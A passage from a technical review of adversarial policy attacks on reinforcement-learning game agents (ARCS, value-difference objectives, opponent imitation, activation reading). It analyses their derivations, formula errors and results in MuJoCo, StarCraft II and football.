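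Jiang and colleagues say that the ARCS rewards target each victim's specific weaknesses, but the reward functions make this hard to believe. The one for You Shall Not Pass rewards the adversary for keeping its torso high, staying in front of the runner and lining up with it sideways. This is a sensible description of good blocking and the opposite of the 2019 adversary's collapse. The sumo prompt requires the agent to learn to stand first. The language model also gets no information about how the victim loses, because its feedback consists only of win rates and reward components. *RDA* (2026) criticizes Eureka for the same limitation and has a model examine images of the agent's behaviour to diagnose failures. The gains from the ARCS rewards could therefore come from ordinary reward design, which helps a humanoid learn to stand and fight within a limited training time. Training against one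 victim with the reward written for another would help distinguish these explanations.

Jiang and colleagues describe the attack as black-box, but their prompt allows the language model to write reward functions that call the victim's policy on any observation, to test how sensitive the policy is. A player in a match can't do this. The three reward functions they print for the MuJoCo games don't call the policy, but all three use the victim's own reward.

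### Finding the critical states

To find the moments that matter, ARCS trains a second policy, $\pi_M$, which looks at each state and outputs 1 or 0. On a 1 the victim acts normally, and on a 0 it takes a random action. The training objective is to make the victim's total reward as low as possible while randomizing between 20 and 40 steps:

$$\min_{\pi_M} \; \mathbb{E}\big[\text{victim's total reward}\big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad 20 \le N \le 40$$

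Here $N$ is the number of randomized steps. Because the policy can randomize only a few steps, it has to choose the ones where random actions do the most harm. ARCS converts the limits into penalties that grow as $N$ moves further outside the range, and solves the problem with PPO.

The idea of attacking at selected moments goes back at least to *Tactics of Adversarial Attack on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2017), which pointed out that attacks are more effective at some steps of an episode than at others. The on-off policy closely resembles the one in *StateMask*, which Cheng and colleagues built to explain an agent's behaviour. They trained their policy with the reverse objective, to randomize the agent's actions at as many steps as possible while keeping its reward the same. The steps that the policy left alone were the critical ones.

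Jiang and colleagues tested their selector by making the victim act randomly, either at the critical states the selector picked or at an equal number of arbitrary states. In humanoid sumo, the victim failed in 65% of matches when left alone, 68% when it acted randomly at arbitrary states and 88% when it did so at critical states. Across three MuJoCo games and three simulated highway tasks, random actions raised the failure rate by 3 to 6 percentage points at arbitrary states and by 23 to 35 at critical states. This matters for the assumption behind $L_{ad}$, because a few dozen deviations at most moments of a match hardly hurt the victim.

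However, training the selector requires overriding the victim's actions during practice matches, and Jiang and colleagues state that their attacker cannot modify those actions. An attacker could override them if it ran the game and the victim on its own machine, but not if it met the victim only as an opponent, except perhaps by practising on a learned copy.

With the critical states in hand, ARCS fine-tunes the adversary. It trains a transition model and a copy of the victim, as Wu and colleagues did, and uses them to compute $\Delta A$, the change in the victim's next action, and $\Delta O$, the change in its next observation. The adversary then receives

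$$R_{total} = R + 0.3\,(\Delta A - \Delta O)\,(1 - \pi_M)$$

The factor $1 - \pi_M$ is 1 at critical states and 0 elsewhere, so the adversary receives the bonus only where a random action would hurt the victim. This is a better filter than saliency here, although it doesn't identify which deviation the adversary should aim for. The definition of the two changes is also incomplete. $\Delta O$ is the difference between the transition model's prediction for the adversary's action and the observation that actually followed. If that action is the one the adversary took, the difference is only the model's error. The bonus is informative only if the action comes from an updated or less random version of the policy, and Jiang and colleagues do not specify whether it does.

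They compared ARCS with the baseline attack and with a later attack by Wu and colleagues that also rewards the adversary for the victim's losses. They ran each method with and without fine-tuning on critical states. The numbers are attack success rates in percent.

| Task | Baseline | Baseline, tuned | Later attack | Later attack, tuned | Written reward | Written reward, tuned (ARCS) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
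| Sumo Humans | 37 | 43 | 51 | 59 | 60 | 65 |
| You Shall Not Pass | 51 | 57 | 74 | 79 | 80 | 85 |
| Kick and Defend | 68 | 75 | 80 | 86 | 87 | 91 |
| Highway merge | 33 | 37 | 38 | 44 | 53 | 60 |
| Highway exit | 28 | 33 | 41 | 45 | 51 | 55 |
| Highway cut-in | 27 | 31 | 33 | 38 | 51 | 54 |

Fine-tuning on critical states added 3 to 8 points to every method on every task. The written reward contributed more, outperforming the later attack by 6 to 9 points in the MuJoCo games and by 10 to 18 on the highway. The table omits the attack by Wu and colleagues, whose loss ARCS reuses, so it doesn't show whether critical states are a better guide than saliency. It also gives single numbers without the spread between training runs, which matters because some of the gains are small. The reward search requires 16 training runs that the other methods don't need.

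More recent attacks have tended to replace deviation with a measure of harm. *Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) bases the adversary's reward on whether the victim completes its mission, with a large reward at the last step if it fails, and uses a learned model to estimate rewards. *Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems* (2026) chains a dynamics model and a substitute policy much as Wu and colleagues did, but adds a third model that uses demonstrations of safe behaviour to learn what counts as a violation. The attack then looks for small changes to the robot's input that lead towards an unsafe state.

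*Vulnerability Analysis for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Zhu, Jiang and Kong, 2026) presents an attacker that disturbs the inputs of a few agents in a cooperating team. The attacker first uses a network that predicts future safety costs to find the most dangerous joint action for those agents, assuming their teammates will respond in whatever way reduces the danger most. It then searches for small input changes that bring each agent's action close to its part of that joint action. This requires access to the agents' policies and the full state of the game, far more than an opponent in a match would have.

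## Attacks on games that are not zero-sum, including StarCraft II

In the action-deviation attack, the adversary's own wins and losses are the only signal of what hurts the victim, and this signal is reliable only if the game is zero-sum. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Policy Learning in Two-player Competitive Games*, train the adversary to maximize its own expected reward minus the victim's.

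### Where the adversary's own reward falls short

The rewards that Bansal and colleagues used for sumo, divided by 1,000, are +1 for a win, −1 for a loss, and −1 to each player for a draw.

| Outcome for the adversary | Adversary's reward | Victim's reward | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win | +1 | −1 | +2 |
| Draw | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| Loss | −1 | +1 | −2 |

An adversary that maximizes its own reward gets −1 whether it draws or loses. If it cannot win, its training doesn't favor always drawing over always losing, although the victim's reward is 2 lower in a draw. The difference in the last column is higher for a draw than for a loss.

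Let $w$, $d$ and $l$ be the shares of matches that the adversary wins, draws and loses. Its average reward is $w - d - l$, which equals $2w - 1$, and the average difference between its reward and the victim's is $2(w - l)$. Ignoring discounting, the baseline attack therefore maximizes the win rate, while the new objective maximizes the win rate minus the loss rate. An adversary that wins 10% of its matches and loses the rest scores −0.8 on the baseline objective and −1.6 on the value difference. An adversary that always draws scores −1 and 0. The baseline objective ranks the first adversary higher, and the value difference ranks the second higher. Which ranking is better depends on whether the attacker wants to win or to stop the victim from winning.

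Rewards given during the match are the other common reason a game is not zero-sum. StarCraft II is a real-time strategy game in which each player gathers resources, builds an army and attacks the other's base. Developers training agents for it usually add small rewards for collecting resources and killing enemy units, because wins are too rare early in training. An adversary can earn many of these rewards by gathering resources near its own base, without harming the victim.

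### The victim's value as a function of the adversary's policy

The new objective is

$$\max_{\pi_\alpha}\; \big(V_\alpha(s) - V_\nu(s)\big)$$

where $V_\nu$ is the victim's expected discounted future reward. The attacker cannot read this from the victim. Guo and colleagues assume that it sees neither the victim's value network nor the observations that network takes as input.

Their solution uses the same reduction as the baseline attack. The victim's policy stays fixed, so training changes nothing except the adversary's policy, here written $\pi$. The victim's future reward then depends only on the state and on $\pi$:

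$$V_\nu^{\pi}(s) = \mathbb{E}_{a_\alpha \sim \pi,\; a_\nu \sim \pi_\nu}\big[R_\nu(s, a_\alpha, a_\nu) + \gamma V_\nu^{\pi}(s')\big]$$

The attacker can learn the victim's value function from recorded matches, just as it learns its own. The network takes the adversary's observation as input, and its training target comes from the victim's rewards. In the MuJoCo games the result is an approximation, because the adversary cannot observe the victim's joint velocities or contact forces, so the network can only predict an average over them.

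The victim's advantage, $A_\nu^{\pi}(s, a_\alpha)$, measures how much an action by the adversary changes the victim's expected reward, compared with the adversary's average behavior in that state. If the victim's expected reward is 0.4 and the adversary could lower it to −0.1 by kneeling, then kneeling has a victim's advantage of −0.5. The attacker wants actions with a high advantage for itself and a low one for the victim.

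### Why an update should not make things worse

Each training update changes the adversary's policy from $\pi$ to a new policy $\pi'$. Guo and colleagues wanted every update to raise the value difference, or at least not lower it. Trust region policy optimization (TRPO), the 2015 predecessor of PPO, has a similar guarantee for a single agent's reward, and they extended it to the value difference.

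The first step is a lemma about how the victim's value changes:

$$V_\nu^{\pi'}(s_0) - V_\nu^{\pi}(s_0) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi'}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t A_\nu^{\pi}(s_t, a_{\alpha,t})\right]$$

The right side evaluates the old policy's advantages on matches played with the new policy. Each advantage can be written as the victim's expected reward at that step, plus $\gamma V_\nu^{\pi}(s_{t+1})$, minus $V_\nu^{\pi}(s_t)$. When these discounted terms are summed along a match, the intermediate values cancel, leaving the total discounted reward under the new policy minus the starting value $V_\nu^{\pi}(s_0)$.

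The lemma is exact, but the attacker cannot use it yet, because it has no matches from a policy it has not adopted. The second step replaces the states that the new policy would visit with the states that the old one visited. This gives an estimate $L_\nu(\pi')$ of the victim's new value. In rock-paper-scissors, which has a single state, the replacement changes nothing. In a longer game it introduces an error that grows as the policies move apart, and the third step bounds that error:

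$$V_\nu^{\pi'} \le L_\nu(\pi') + C_2\, D, \qquad C_2 = \frac{4\gamma \max_{s,a}|A_\nu^{\pi}(s,a)|}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

Here $D$ is the largest Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the old and new policies in any state. KL divergence measures how much two probability distributions differ, and it is zero when they are the same. TRPO already supplies a matching bound from below for the adversary's own value, $V_\alpha^{\pi'} \ge L_\alpha(\pi') - C_1 D$, where $C_1$ has the same form but contains the adversary's advantage. Subtracting one bound from the other gives

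$$V_\alpha^{\pi'} - V_\nu^{\pi'} \;\ge\; L_\alpha(\pi') - L_\nu(\pi') - (C_1 + C_2)\,D$$

Call the right-hand side $M(\pi')$. If the policy does not change, $D$ is zero and both estimates are exact, so $M(\pi)$ equals the current value difference. The true value difference of a new policy is at least $M(\pi')$, so every update that raises $M$ above $M(\pi)$ also raises the true value difference.

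### The penalty constant

Guo and colleagues print the constant in front of $D$ as $C_1 - C_2$ in both the paper and its supplement. The minus sign does not follow from the two bounds, because the adversary's value has a penalty subtracted from it and the victim's has one added. Subtracting the second bound from the first therefore adds the two penalties together.

The error is easy to see in a zero-sum game, where each player's advantage is the negative of the other's, so $C_1$ equals $C_2$ and the printed penalty is zero. The formula would then imply that an update of any size guarantees improvement. The correct penalty is $2C_1$, because the value difference in such a game is twice the adversary's own value.

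Guo and colleagues argue in a footnote that $C_1 - C_2$ is positive because each update increases the value difference. But the constants depend on the players' largest advantages, and a growing value difference does not determine which of these is bigger.

The slip does not affect the algorithm, which never computes the constant. With a discount of 0.99 and maximum advantages of 1, $C_1 + C_2$ is 79,200. The value difference in the example game can rise by at most 4, so no update with a divergence above about 0.00005 could raise $M$. Schulman and colleagues report that PPO's first update on one simulated robot had a divergence of about 0.02, roughly 400 times that threshold. Guo and colleagues replace the penalty with a limit on the average divergence, as TRPO does, and then replace that limit with clipping, as PPO does, so the theorem motivates the final algorithm but does not apply to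 it.

### The clipped objective

With $r_t$ for PPO's probability ratio and $c_t$ for its clipped version, the objective that Guo and colleagues print is the average over the batch of

$$\min\big(r_t A_{\alpha,t},\; c_t A_{\alpha,t}\big) \;-\; \min\big(r_t A_{\nu,t},\; c_t A_{\nu,t}\big)$$

The full training loop runs as follows:

1. Initialize the adversary's policy and two value networks, one for each player's reward. Both take the adversary's observation as input.
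2. Play a batch of matches against the frozen victim, recording the rewards of both players.
3. At each step, compute both advantages from the recorded reward and the matching value network.
4. Update the adversary's policy to increase the clipped objective.
5. Update both value networks to reduce their prediction errors, and return to step 2.

The extra network and the longer objective increase training time. On a server with 32 processors, training took 20 hours instead of 16 in You Shall Not Pass, and 32 instead of 23 in Kick and Defend. The only new setting is the weight on the victim's term. Guo and colleagues varied it from 1 to 4, found little difference, and kept it at 1.

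The first half of the objective is ordinary PPO, which takes a minimum so that the objective never overstates the benefit of a change. The second half, the victim's term, subtracts a minimum, so it can overstate the benefit. The table shows what the victim's term contributes at a clip range of 0.2, next to a conservative version that subtracts the maximum instead.

| Victim's advantage | Ratio $r_t$ | Without clipping | As printed | Cautious version |
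|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 (the action hurts the victim) | 1.5 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| −0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.25 |
| +0.5 (the action helps the victim) | 1.5 | −0.75 | −0.60 | −0.75 |
| +0.5 | 0.5 | −0.25 | −0.25 | −0.40 |

When an action hurts the victim, the printed term keeps rewarding the attacker for using it more often, well past a ratio of 1.2. At a ratio of 3 the term is 1.5, while the cautious version is still 0.6. When an action helps the victim, the printed term keeps rewarding a lower probability all the way to zero. The clipping takes effect only when the update has gone the wrong way, where it flattens the objective and removes the gradient that would have corrected the mistake. So for both signs of the advantage, the "min" in the victim's term fails to limit the update.

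The adversary's half of the objective is still clipped, but the other half keeps rewarding larger policy changes. In a zero-sum game the printed objective simplifies to $r_t A_{\alpha,t} + c_t A_{\alpha,t}$. For the rock-paper-scissors attacker who starts from equal probabilities, paper has an advantage of 0.3. The printed objective rises from 0.72 at a ratio of 1.2 to 1.26 at a ratio of 3, where the attacker always plays paper. Twice the PPO objective would stay at 0.72 beyond a ratio of 1.2.

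The supplement repeats the formula, and so does *Curiosity-Driven and Victim-Aware Adversarial Policies* (Gong, Yang and colleagues, 2022), which builds a later attack on it. If the experiments used the formula as printed, only the small number of passes over each batch, the learning rate and the cap on gradient size restrained the victim's half. The flaw did not prevent the attack from training successfully, and the attack's results varied less between runs than the baseline's. Replacing the second "min" with "max" might improve the attack.

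Guo and colleagues also tested a version without the monotonic property, which paired TRPO's objective for the adversary with a plain network estimate of the victim's value. It did worse than the full method in all five games, did worse than the baseline in every game but You Shall Not Pass, and won no games in StarCraft II. They conclude that the monotonic guarantee is crucial. But the full method's clipped objective doesn't keep the guarantee either, so the experiment compares two ways of estimating the victim's part of the objective. The results do suggest that using a careless estimate of the victim's value is worse than leaving it out.

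### What the attacker must see

Unlike the baseline, the method requires the victim's reward at every step. Guo and colleagues consider this realistic because rewards follow from the outcome of the match and from statistics such as enemies killed and resources collected, which they say are always available to each player. This is clearly true of the outcome but doubtful for resources, since a StarCraft player in a normal match cannot see how much an opponent has mined. An attacker with its own copy of the game, however, can read that number directly.

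As a fallback, they suggest training the adversary in a setting where the rewards are visible, then using it in another setting. To test how well adversaries transfer, they played the strongest of six against a second agent it had not trained against. The adversary's non-loss rate fell from 91% to 70% in Kick and Defend and from 89% to 60% in You Shall Not Pass, but only from 98% to 92% in StarCraft II. An attacker who could train against the actual victim in a private copy of the game would avoid this drop.

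In a strictly zero-sum game, the extra information does not help the adversary. The victim's reward is always the negative of the adversary's, so $V_\nu = -V_\alpha$ and the value difference is $2V_\alpha$. Doubling an objective does not change which policy maximizes it, so the best policy is the same as the baseline's. With the cautious version of the clipping, the training objective is also exactly twice PPO's.

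*PATROL* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2023) proposed a defence that trains agents towards a Nash equilibrium, but its proof that such an agent has a guaranteed minimum performance also relies on the game being zero-sum. In the example game, suppose that each player wins half the matches at equilibrium, so both average 0. If the opponent switches to forcing a draw every time, both average −1. The equilibrium condition does not exclude this switch, because it lowers the opponent's own average, but it lowers the victim's average by the same amount.

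### StarCraft II

StarCraft II's scripted bots, which come in seven levels of difficulty, follow rules instead of a trained policy, so Guo and colleagues trained their own victim. They used PPO with self-play to train two agents that each won more than 94% of matches against all the scripted bots, then attacked one and kept the other as a normal opponent. Both players control the Zerg, one of the game's three factions, and choose among 165 macro actions, each of which combines several basic commands for collecting resources, constructing buildings, producing units, upgrading technology or fighting. Training on a full-size map had taken other researchers about two days and more than 3,000 processors, so the matches took place on a small map made for training. Results against this victim are therefore not evidence about agents that play the full game at a professional level.

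The reward is 1 for a win, 0 for a tie and −1 for a loss, with additional rewards during the match for kills and resources. Averaged over six runs, the value-difference adversary's win rate peaked at 98% during training, and the baseline's peaked at 31%. Guo and colleagues attribute the gap to the intermediate rewards. An adversary that earns more of them barely reduces what the victim earns, so the baseline's objective provides little incentive to interfere with the victim.

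In an experiment at the end of the supplement, Guo and colleagues removed the intermediate rewards and kept only 1, 0 and −1, which makes the game zero-sum. The baseline then also won 98% of games, so plain PPO could beat the victim just as easily when the attacker trained on wins and losses.

That is also how Gleave and colleagues trained their adversaries. The 31% therefore measures a baseline trained on a reward its designers would probably not have chosen, and the 67-point gap does not show that the baseline is weak against this victim. The new objective does learn faster. With the intermediate rewards, it levelled off after about 0.8 million steps, while training on outcomes alone took 1.6 million. The value difference lets an attacker learn from frequent rewards without pursuing those that do the victim no harm.

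The supplement also contains a passage, apparently a reviewer's comment left in by accident, that makes a similar objection. Its writer points out that the 2019 attack was meant to hurt one particular victim, not to serve the adversary's own interests, and that the fair baseline in StarCraft II would be to train the adversary only to minimize the victim's reward. Guo and colleagues did run this baseline, and the adversary almost never won or tied.

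They attribute the failure to the map. The two bases start in different corners, so the adversary has to find the victim before it can interfere, and by then the victim has an army strong enough to repel it. An adversary that gets no reward for building its own economy never acquires the means to attack. The combined objective produced an adversary that first gathers resources and builds an army, and then disrupts the victim's, which is a sensible strategy against any StarCraft opponent.

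### The MuJoCo games and the draw rule

The gains in the MuJoCo games are smaller. The table gives the highest average rates over six runs.

| Game | Baseline wins | Value difference wins | Value difference wins or draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kick and Defend | 70% | 80% | 81% |
| You Shall Not Pass | 51% | 73% | 73% |
| Sumo Humans | 36% | 51% | 86% |
| Sumo Ants | few | few | 88% |
| StarCraft II | 31% | 98% | 98% |

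For each MuJoCo game, Guo and colleagues trained an adversary with the baseline attack, played it against the released agents, and chose the agent that beat it most often as the victim. This selection makes the baseline look weaker than it would against a typical agent. You Shall Not Pass is an exception because it has only one released runner.

Gong and colleagues later reran the released code of the value-difference attack with five random seeds. The attack won 76% in Kick and Defend, 66% in You Shall Not Pass, 43% in Sumo Humans and 96% in StarCraft II. These figures are 2 to 8 percentage points lower than the originals, a good replication by the standards of this field. The code did not specify a StarCraft II version, so Gong and colleagues chose a version and map that reproduced the earlier result.

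The rewards in You Shall Not Pass may explain part of the gain there. Under the original rules, a blocker that stops the runner gets +1000 if it is still standing and 0 if it has fallen, while the runner gets −1000 either way. Suppose the adversary can either block normally, which stops the runner 47% of the time, or lie on the ground. Judged by its own reward, lying down is worthwhile only if it stops the runner at least 94% of the time. Judged by the value difference, 63% is enough, because that objective also counts the runner's loss. The value difference would therefore favour the collapsing adversary if Guo and colleagues trained both attacks on these rewards, as their description of the games suggests. They also say that they did not try a zero-sum version because agents in the MuJoCo games cannot learn basic behaviour such as standing without intermediate rewards. Yet the 2019 adversaries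 succeeded without such rewards.

In Sumo Humans, draws make up 35 of the 86 points in the last column, as expected when the objective is to maximize wins minus losses.

The effect is clearest in Sumo Ants. Neither attack won many matches, which Gleave and colleagues had also found. But the value-difference adversary avoided losing in about 88% of matches, about 37 percentage points more than the baseline on average, by jumping out of the arena. Under the rules that Guo and colleagues used, a match ends in a draw if a player falls from the arena before touching its opponent. A draw is no worse for the adversary than a loss, and it denies the victim a win, which adds 2 points to the value difference.

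The baseline adversary in the same game stayed still. The discount factor may explain the contrast. With a discount of 0.99, a penalty that arrives 100 steps later counts for only 37% as much, so an adversary trained only on its own reward gets a higher return by delaying the −1 as long as possible. Under the value difference, a draw is worth 0 whenever it happens, so an early exit does not lower the adversary's return.

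Under the 2019 version of the rules, the same jump would count as a loss, so the trick would not work. As a further check, Gong and colleagues tested the value-difference attack in Run to Goal Ants, a race between two ant robots that cannot leave the arena. The attack won 3% of matches and avoided losing in 22%.

Guo and colleagues describe this as exploiting the unfairness of the game. It reveals a fault in the rules that a developer would want to know about before holding a tournament. It is not much of an attack on the victim's policy, since the adversary would get the same draw against almost any opponent it could avoid touching.

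### Blinding the victim

To distinguish between these explanations, Guo and colleagues repeated the 2019 study's masking test, this time setting to zero every part of the victim's observation that described the adversary. The table shows the share of matches that the victim won or drew.

| Game | Against value difference, sighted | Blinded | Against baseline, sighted | Blinded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
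| Kick and Defend | 14% | 94% | 45% | 97% |
| You Shall Not Pass | 26% | 98% | 48% | 97% |
| Sumo Humans | 53% | 67% | 65% | 68% |
| Sumo Ants | 86% | 87% | 91% | 95% |
| StarCraft II | 2% | 24% | 64% | 98% |

In Kick and Defend and You Shall Not Pass, both attacks fail once the victim can't see the adversary, so both depend on confusing it. The stronger adversary does this more effectively. In Sumo Ants, blinding the victim makes no difference to the value-difference attack, because the adversary can force a draw by jumping whatever the victim observes. The adversary also did almost as well against an ant it had not trained against, with a non-loss rate of 88% compared with 89% against its original victim. This fits an exploit of the rules, which should transfer to new victims better than an exploit of one network's weaknesses.

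The results in Sumo Humans are harder to interpret. Against the baseline adversary, the blinded victim won only 12% of its matches, compared with 34% when it could see its opponent, but it drew more of them. Blinding makes the victim less likely to be fooled, but also less likely to push its opponent over.

The blinded StarCraft II victim recovered only from 2% to 24% against the value-difference adversary, and it won 4% of matches outright. In a rerun by Gong and colleagues, it recovered from 2% to 18%. Confusing the victim through its observations can therefore explain only a small part of the attack's success. The rules don't explain it either, because the adversary won these matches instead of drawing them. Most likely, the adversary plays StarCraft well against this kind of opponent, as Guo and colleagues also suggest.

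The adversary also lost only 8% of its matches against the second self-play agent. Guo and colleagues trained other adversaries against mediocre victims, which had stopped self-play early and won an average of 18% of their matches against the fully trained ones. The StarCraft II adversary from this experiment won 90% of its matches against the fully trained victim, which it had never played. It therefore probably did not rely on a quirk of one network, although agents trained in the same way may share some weaknesses.

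The blinding test is less conclusive in StarCraft II than in the MuJoCo games, because a player that cannot see enemy units has trouble defending its base. The blinded victim won or tied 98% of its matches against the baseline adversary, so blinding does not cripple it. But that adversary was weak, and Guo and colleagues do not report how the blinded victim fares against a normal opponent. Gleave and colleagues ran that control in You Shall Not Pass and found that blinding makes a runner worse against ordinary play. Without that control in StarCraft II, blindness itself could be part of the reason the victim did not recover more.

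## Predicting the victim or reading its network

Wu and colleagues train a copy of the victim, but their adversary uses it only during training, to compute one term of the objective. After training, the adversary acts only on its own observations. An attacker can also give the adversary information about the victim when it chooses each move, such as a forecast of the victim's next action or the activations of the victim's network.

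Predicting a frozen victim's actions or reading its network can raise the adversary's best attainable win rate only if the victim observes or remembers something that the adversary doesn't. The victim's action probabilities are a fixed function of its observations and any memory it has. If the adversary observes the same things, its own network can in principle learn that function from play, and the best response already takes it into account. The extra information can still make a best response easier to find.

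### Forecasting the next action from play

Bui, Mai and Nguyen (2022), in *Imitating Opponent to Win*, train an imitator of the victim alongside the adversary. They worry that an adversary trained only on past matches will do badly in situations those matches did not reach, and they expect a model of the victim to generalize better.

The imitator learns through generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), which uses two networks. The imitator, $\tilde\pi_\nu$, maps a state to an action. The discriminator, $D$, takes a state and an action and outputs a number between 0 and 1, which should be high if the action came from the real victim and low if it came from the imitator. The two train against each other:

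$$\max_{\tilde\pi_\nu}\,\min_D\;\; \mathbb{E}_{\tilde\pi_\nu}\Big[\sum_t \log D(s_t,a_{\nu,t})\Big] + \mathbb{E}_{\pi_\nu}\Big[\sum_t \log\big(1-D(s_t,a_{\nu,t})\big)\Big]$$

In effect, the imitator receives a reward of $\log D$ at every step, which is −0.1 for an action the discriminator scores at 0.9 and −2.3 for one it scores at 0.1. The printed objective also subtracts a multiple of the imitator's entropy, which measures how random its actions are. In the original GAIL, the imitator minimizes the objective, so this term encourages varied actions. Here the imitator maximizes it, so the term discourages them, which is probably a mistake.

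The forecast enters the attack as an extra input. The adversary's policy becomes $\pi_\alpha(a_\alpha \mid s_t, \tilde a_{\nu,t})$, where $\tilde a_{\nu,t}$ is the action that the imitator expects from the victim. One round of training runs as follows:

1. The adversary plays a batch of matches against the frozen victim, and the attacker records the states and the victim's actions.
2. The discriminator trains to tell the victim's actions from the imitator's.
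3. The imitator trains with PPO or TRPO to produce actions that the discriminator takes for the victim's.
4. The updated imitator forecasts the victim's action in each state.
5. The adversary trains with PPO or TRPO on the states and forecasts, with reward $r_\alpha - r_\nu$ at each step.

The reward in step 5 simplifies the value-difference objective that Guo and colleagues used. Because expected rewards add up, the difference between the two players' values equals the value of a single agent that receives $r_\alpha - r_\nu$. Ordinary PPO can maximize this value with one clipped term, which avoids the faulty clipping in the victim's half of their formula.

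The imitator receives the same state as the victim. Bui and colleagues write as if both players observed a common state, but in the MuJoCo games the victim also observes its own joint velocities and contact forces. A forecast based on these can give the adversary information missing from its own observations. Giving the imitator the victim's state also means that the attacker needs the victim's observations and rewards as well as its actions.

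### Shifting data and a stronger imitator

Ordinary imitation learning uses a fixed set of expert recordings. Here the victim's policy is fixed, but the situations it meets depend on the adversary, which changes with every update. An imitator that has learned how a runner moves past a clumsy, barely trained adversary must later predict how the runner staggers in front of one lying on the floor. Updating the imitator also changes the adversary's input, and therefore the next batch of matches.

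Bui and colleagues prove a bound on how much this matters. Suppose the imitator and discriminator trained fully against one adversary, $\pi_\alpha$, and then face the final adversary, $\pi_\alpha^*$. Their score on the imitation objective differs from that of a pair trained against the final adversary by at most

$$2K \max_s \sqrt{D_{KL}\big(\pi_\alpha(\cdot|s)\,\|\,\pi_\alpha^*(\cdot|s)\big)}$$

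where $K$ depends on the discount, the largest reward and how close the discriminator's output can get to 0 or 1. So if the adversary settles down, the imitator's score converges to the one it should have. The theorem doesn't show that the adversary will settle down, and it concerns the score, not the accuracy of the forecasts.

The bound is also very loose. With a discount of 0.99, rewards of at most 1 and a discriminator that stays between 0.1 and 0.9, $2K$ is about 131,000. A divergence of 0.01 between the two adversaries then allows a gap of about 13,000, but the objective, leaving out the entropy term, can vary by only about 640. The theorem is therefore useful only at the end of training, when updates become tiny.

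Early in training the attacker has few recordings of the victim, and GAIL normally needs many. Bui and colleagues therefore add the negative of the adversary's reward to the imitator's, so the imitator earns $\log D - r_\alpha$ at each step. It learns both to resemble the victim and to beat the adversary, which makes it a stronger version of the victim. However, the adversary still plays the real victim, so the imitator's predictions are less accurate when it chooses better moves than the victim will.

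The extra reward makes sense only if the imitator plays its own matches against the adversary, since $r_\alpha$ must result from the imitator's actions. The imitator does play them in the description of its update, but the main text's outline of the full algorithm samples only matches between the adversary and the real victim. An attacker who follows the update description has to run a copy of the game in which the imitator controls the victim's body.

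### Results with an imitator

Bui and colleagues tested the attack on the released MuJoCo agents, with and without the stronger imitator. The table gives the percentage of 1,000 matches that each opponent won, with the percentage it won or drew in parentheses.

| Game | Normal opponent | Baseline attack | Value difference | With imitator | With stronger imitator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kick and Defend | 28 (29) | 48 (49) | 80 (80) | 85 (86) | 89 (90) |
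| You Shall Not Pass | 38 (38) | 56 (56) | 68 (68) | 58 (58) | 67 (67) |
| Sumo Humans | 7 (7) | 22 (61) | 36 (77) | 73 (88) | 72 (87) |
| Sumo Ants | 39 (56) | 10 (41) | 2 (81) | 2 (81) | 3 (80) |

The imitator's largest gain was in Sumo Humans, where it won twice as often as the value-difference attack. Its adversary kneels on both knees and dodges the victim's charges. In Kick and Defend the gain was 5 to 9 points. In You Shall Not Pass the plain imitator did 10 points worse than the value-difference attack, and the stronger imitator only matched it. In Sumo Ants all three newer attacks produced draws rather than wins.

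These comparisons change two things at once, because the imitator attack also replaces the formula of Guo and colleagues with a single reward. An adversary trained on $r_\alpha - r_\nu$ without a forecast would separate the two effects, but Bui and colleagues did not include one in the comparison.

They tested whether the trained adversaries use the forecast by setting to zero the parts of their observations that describe the victim, while leaving the forecast in place. In Sumo Humans the value-difference adversary's win rate fell from 36% to 1%, while the imitator adversary's fell only from 73% to 69%. So the forecast is a good substitute for watching the victim in this game, although the test doesn't show how much it adds for an adversary that can also see the victim. In You Shall Not Pass the trained adversaries' win rates fell by at most 8 points, with or without a forecast, while the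 normal blocker's fell from 38% to 1%.

In Kick and Defend, all five opponents, including the normal goalie, had exactly the same win and draw rates blinded as sighted. This would be very unlikely by chance over 1,000 matches each, so the blinding probably had no effect in that game.

### Reading the victim's activations

An attacker with access to the victim's network doesn't need to imitate it. In *Red Teaming with Mind Reading*, Casper, Killian and colleagues (2022) run the victim's network during the match and add some of its internal numbers to the adversary's observations. This requires white-box access, which developers testing their own agents have but outside attackers usually lack, so they present the method mainly as a tool for finding faults before release.

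Casper and colleagues used Google Research Football, in which each agent controls a team of eleven. The agents observe the pitch as a stack of simple images that mark the two teams, the ball and the active player, and they choose among 19 actions. The reward is 1 for scoring a goal, -1 for conceding one, and 0.1 for moving the ball a tenth of the way down the field. The researchers trained 20 victims for 50 million steps each. Each victim played a scripted bot for the first half of training and another trained agent for the second half, with a penalty on random behaviour to make its play more consistent.

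The extra input is a vector $m_t$, which the attacker reads from the victim's network in the same time step in which the adversary has to act. They compared four versions:

- Control: nothing, as in the baseline attack.
- Action and value: the victim's probabilities for its 19 actions and its estimate of its own future reward.
- Activations: the output of the network's last hidden layer, from which the network computes both its action and its value.
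- Full: all of these.

The action probabilities help the adversary predict the victim's next action. The value estimate helps it learn its own value function, because the two players' values are roughly negatives of each other in a nearly zero-sum game. The activations summarize in detail how the victim represents the state of the game. The adversary's network receives $m_t$ at its first and last fully connected layers, so it can learn both complex and simple ways to use the information. The rest of the algorithm is ordinary PPO.

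All three white-box versions learned faster than the control and scored higher after 50 million steps. The two that included activations did best, scoring as well after 5 million steps as the control did after 50 million. One-sided t-tests across the 20 victims gave p-values of 0.006 for action and value, 0.00001 for activations and 0.00002 for the full version. Twenty separately trained victims are a better sample than most attacks in this field have, though these victims had far less training than the MuJoCo agents.

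But the gain may come from features that would help the adversary play football against any opponent. The activations come from a network trained on football for 50 million steps, and an adversary that starts from random weights receives those features without having to learn them. This would also explain why the activations helped more than the action probabilities, which describe the victim's next move more directly. Giving the adversary another trained agent's activations would test this explanation, but the experiment has no such control. Casper and colleagues count any policy that makes the victim fail as adversarial, so the distinction matters less to them than to someone looking for this particular victim's weaknesses.

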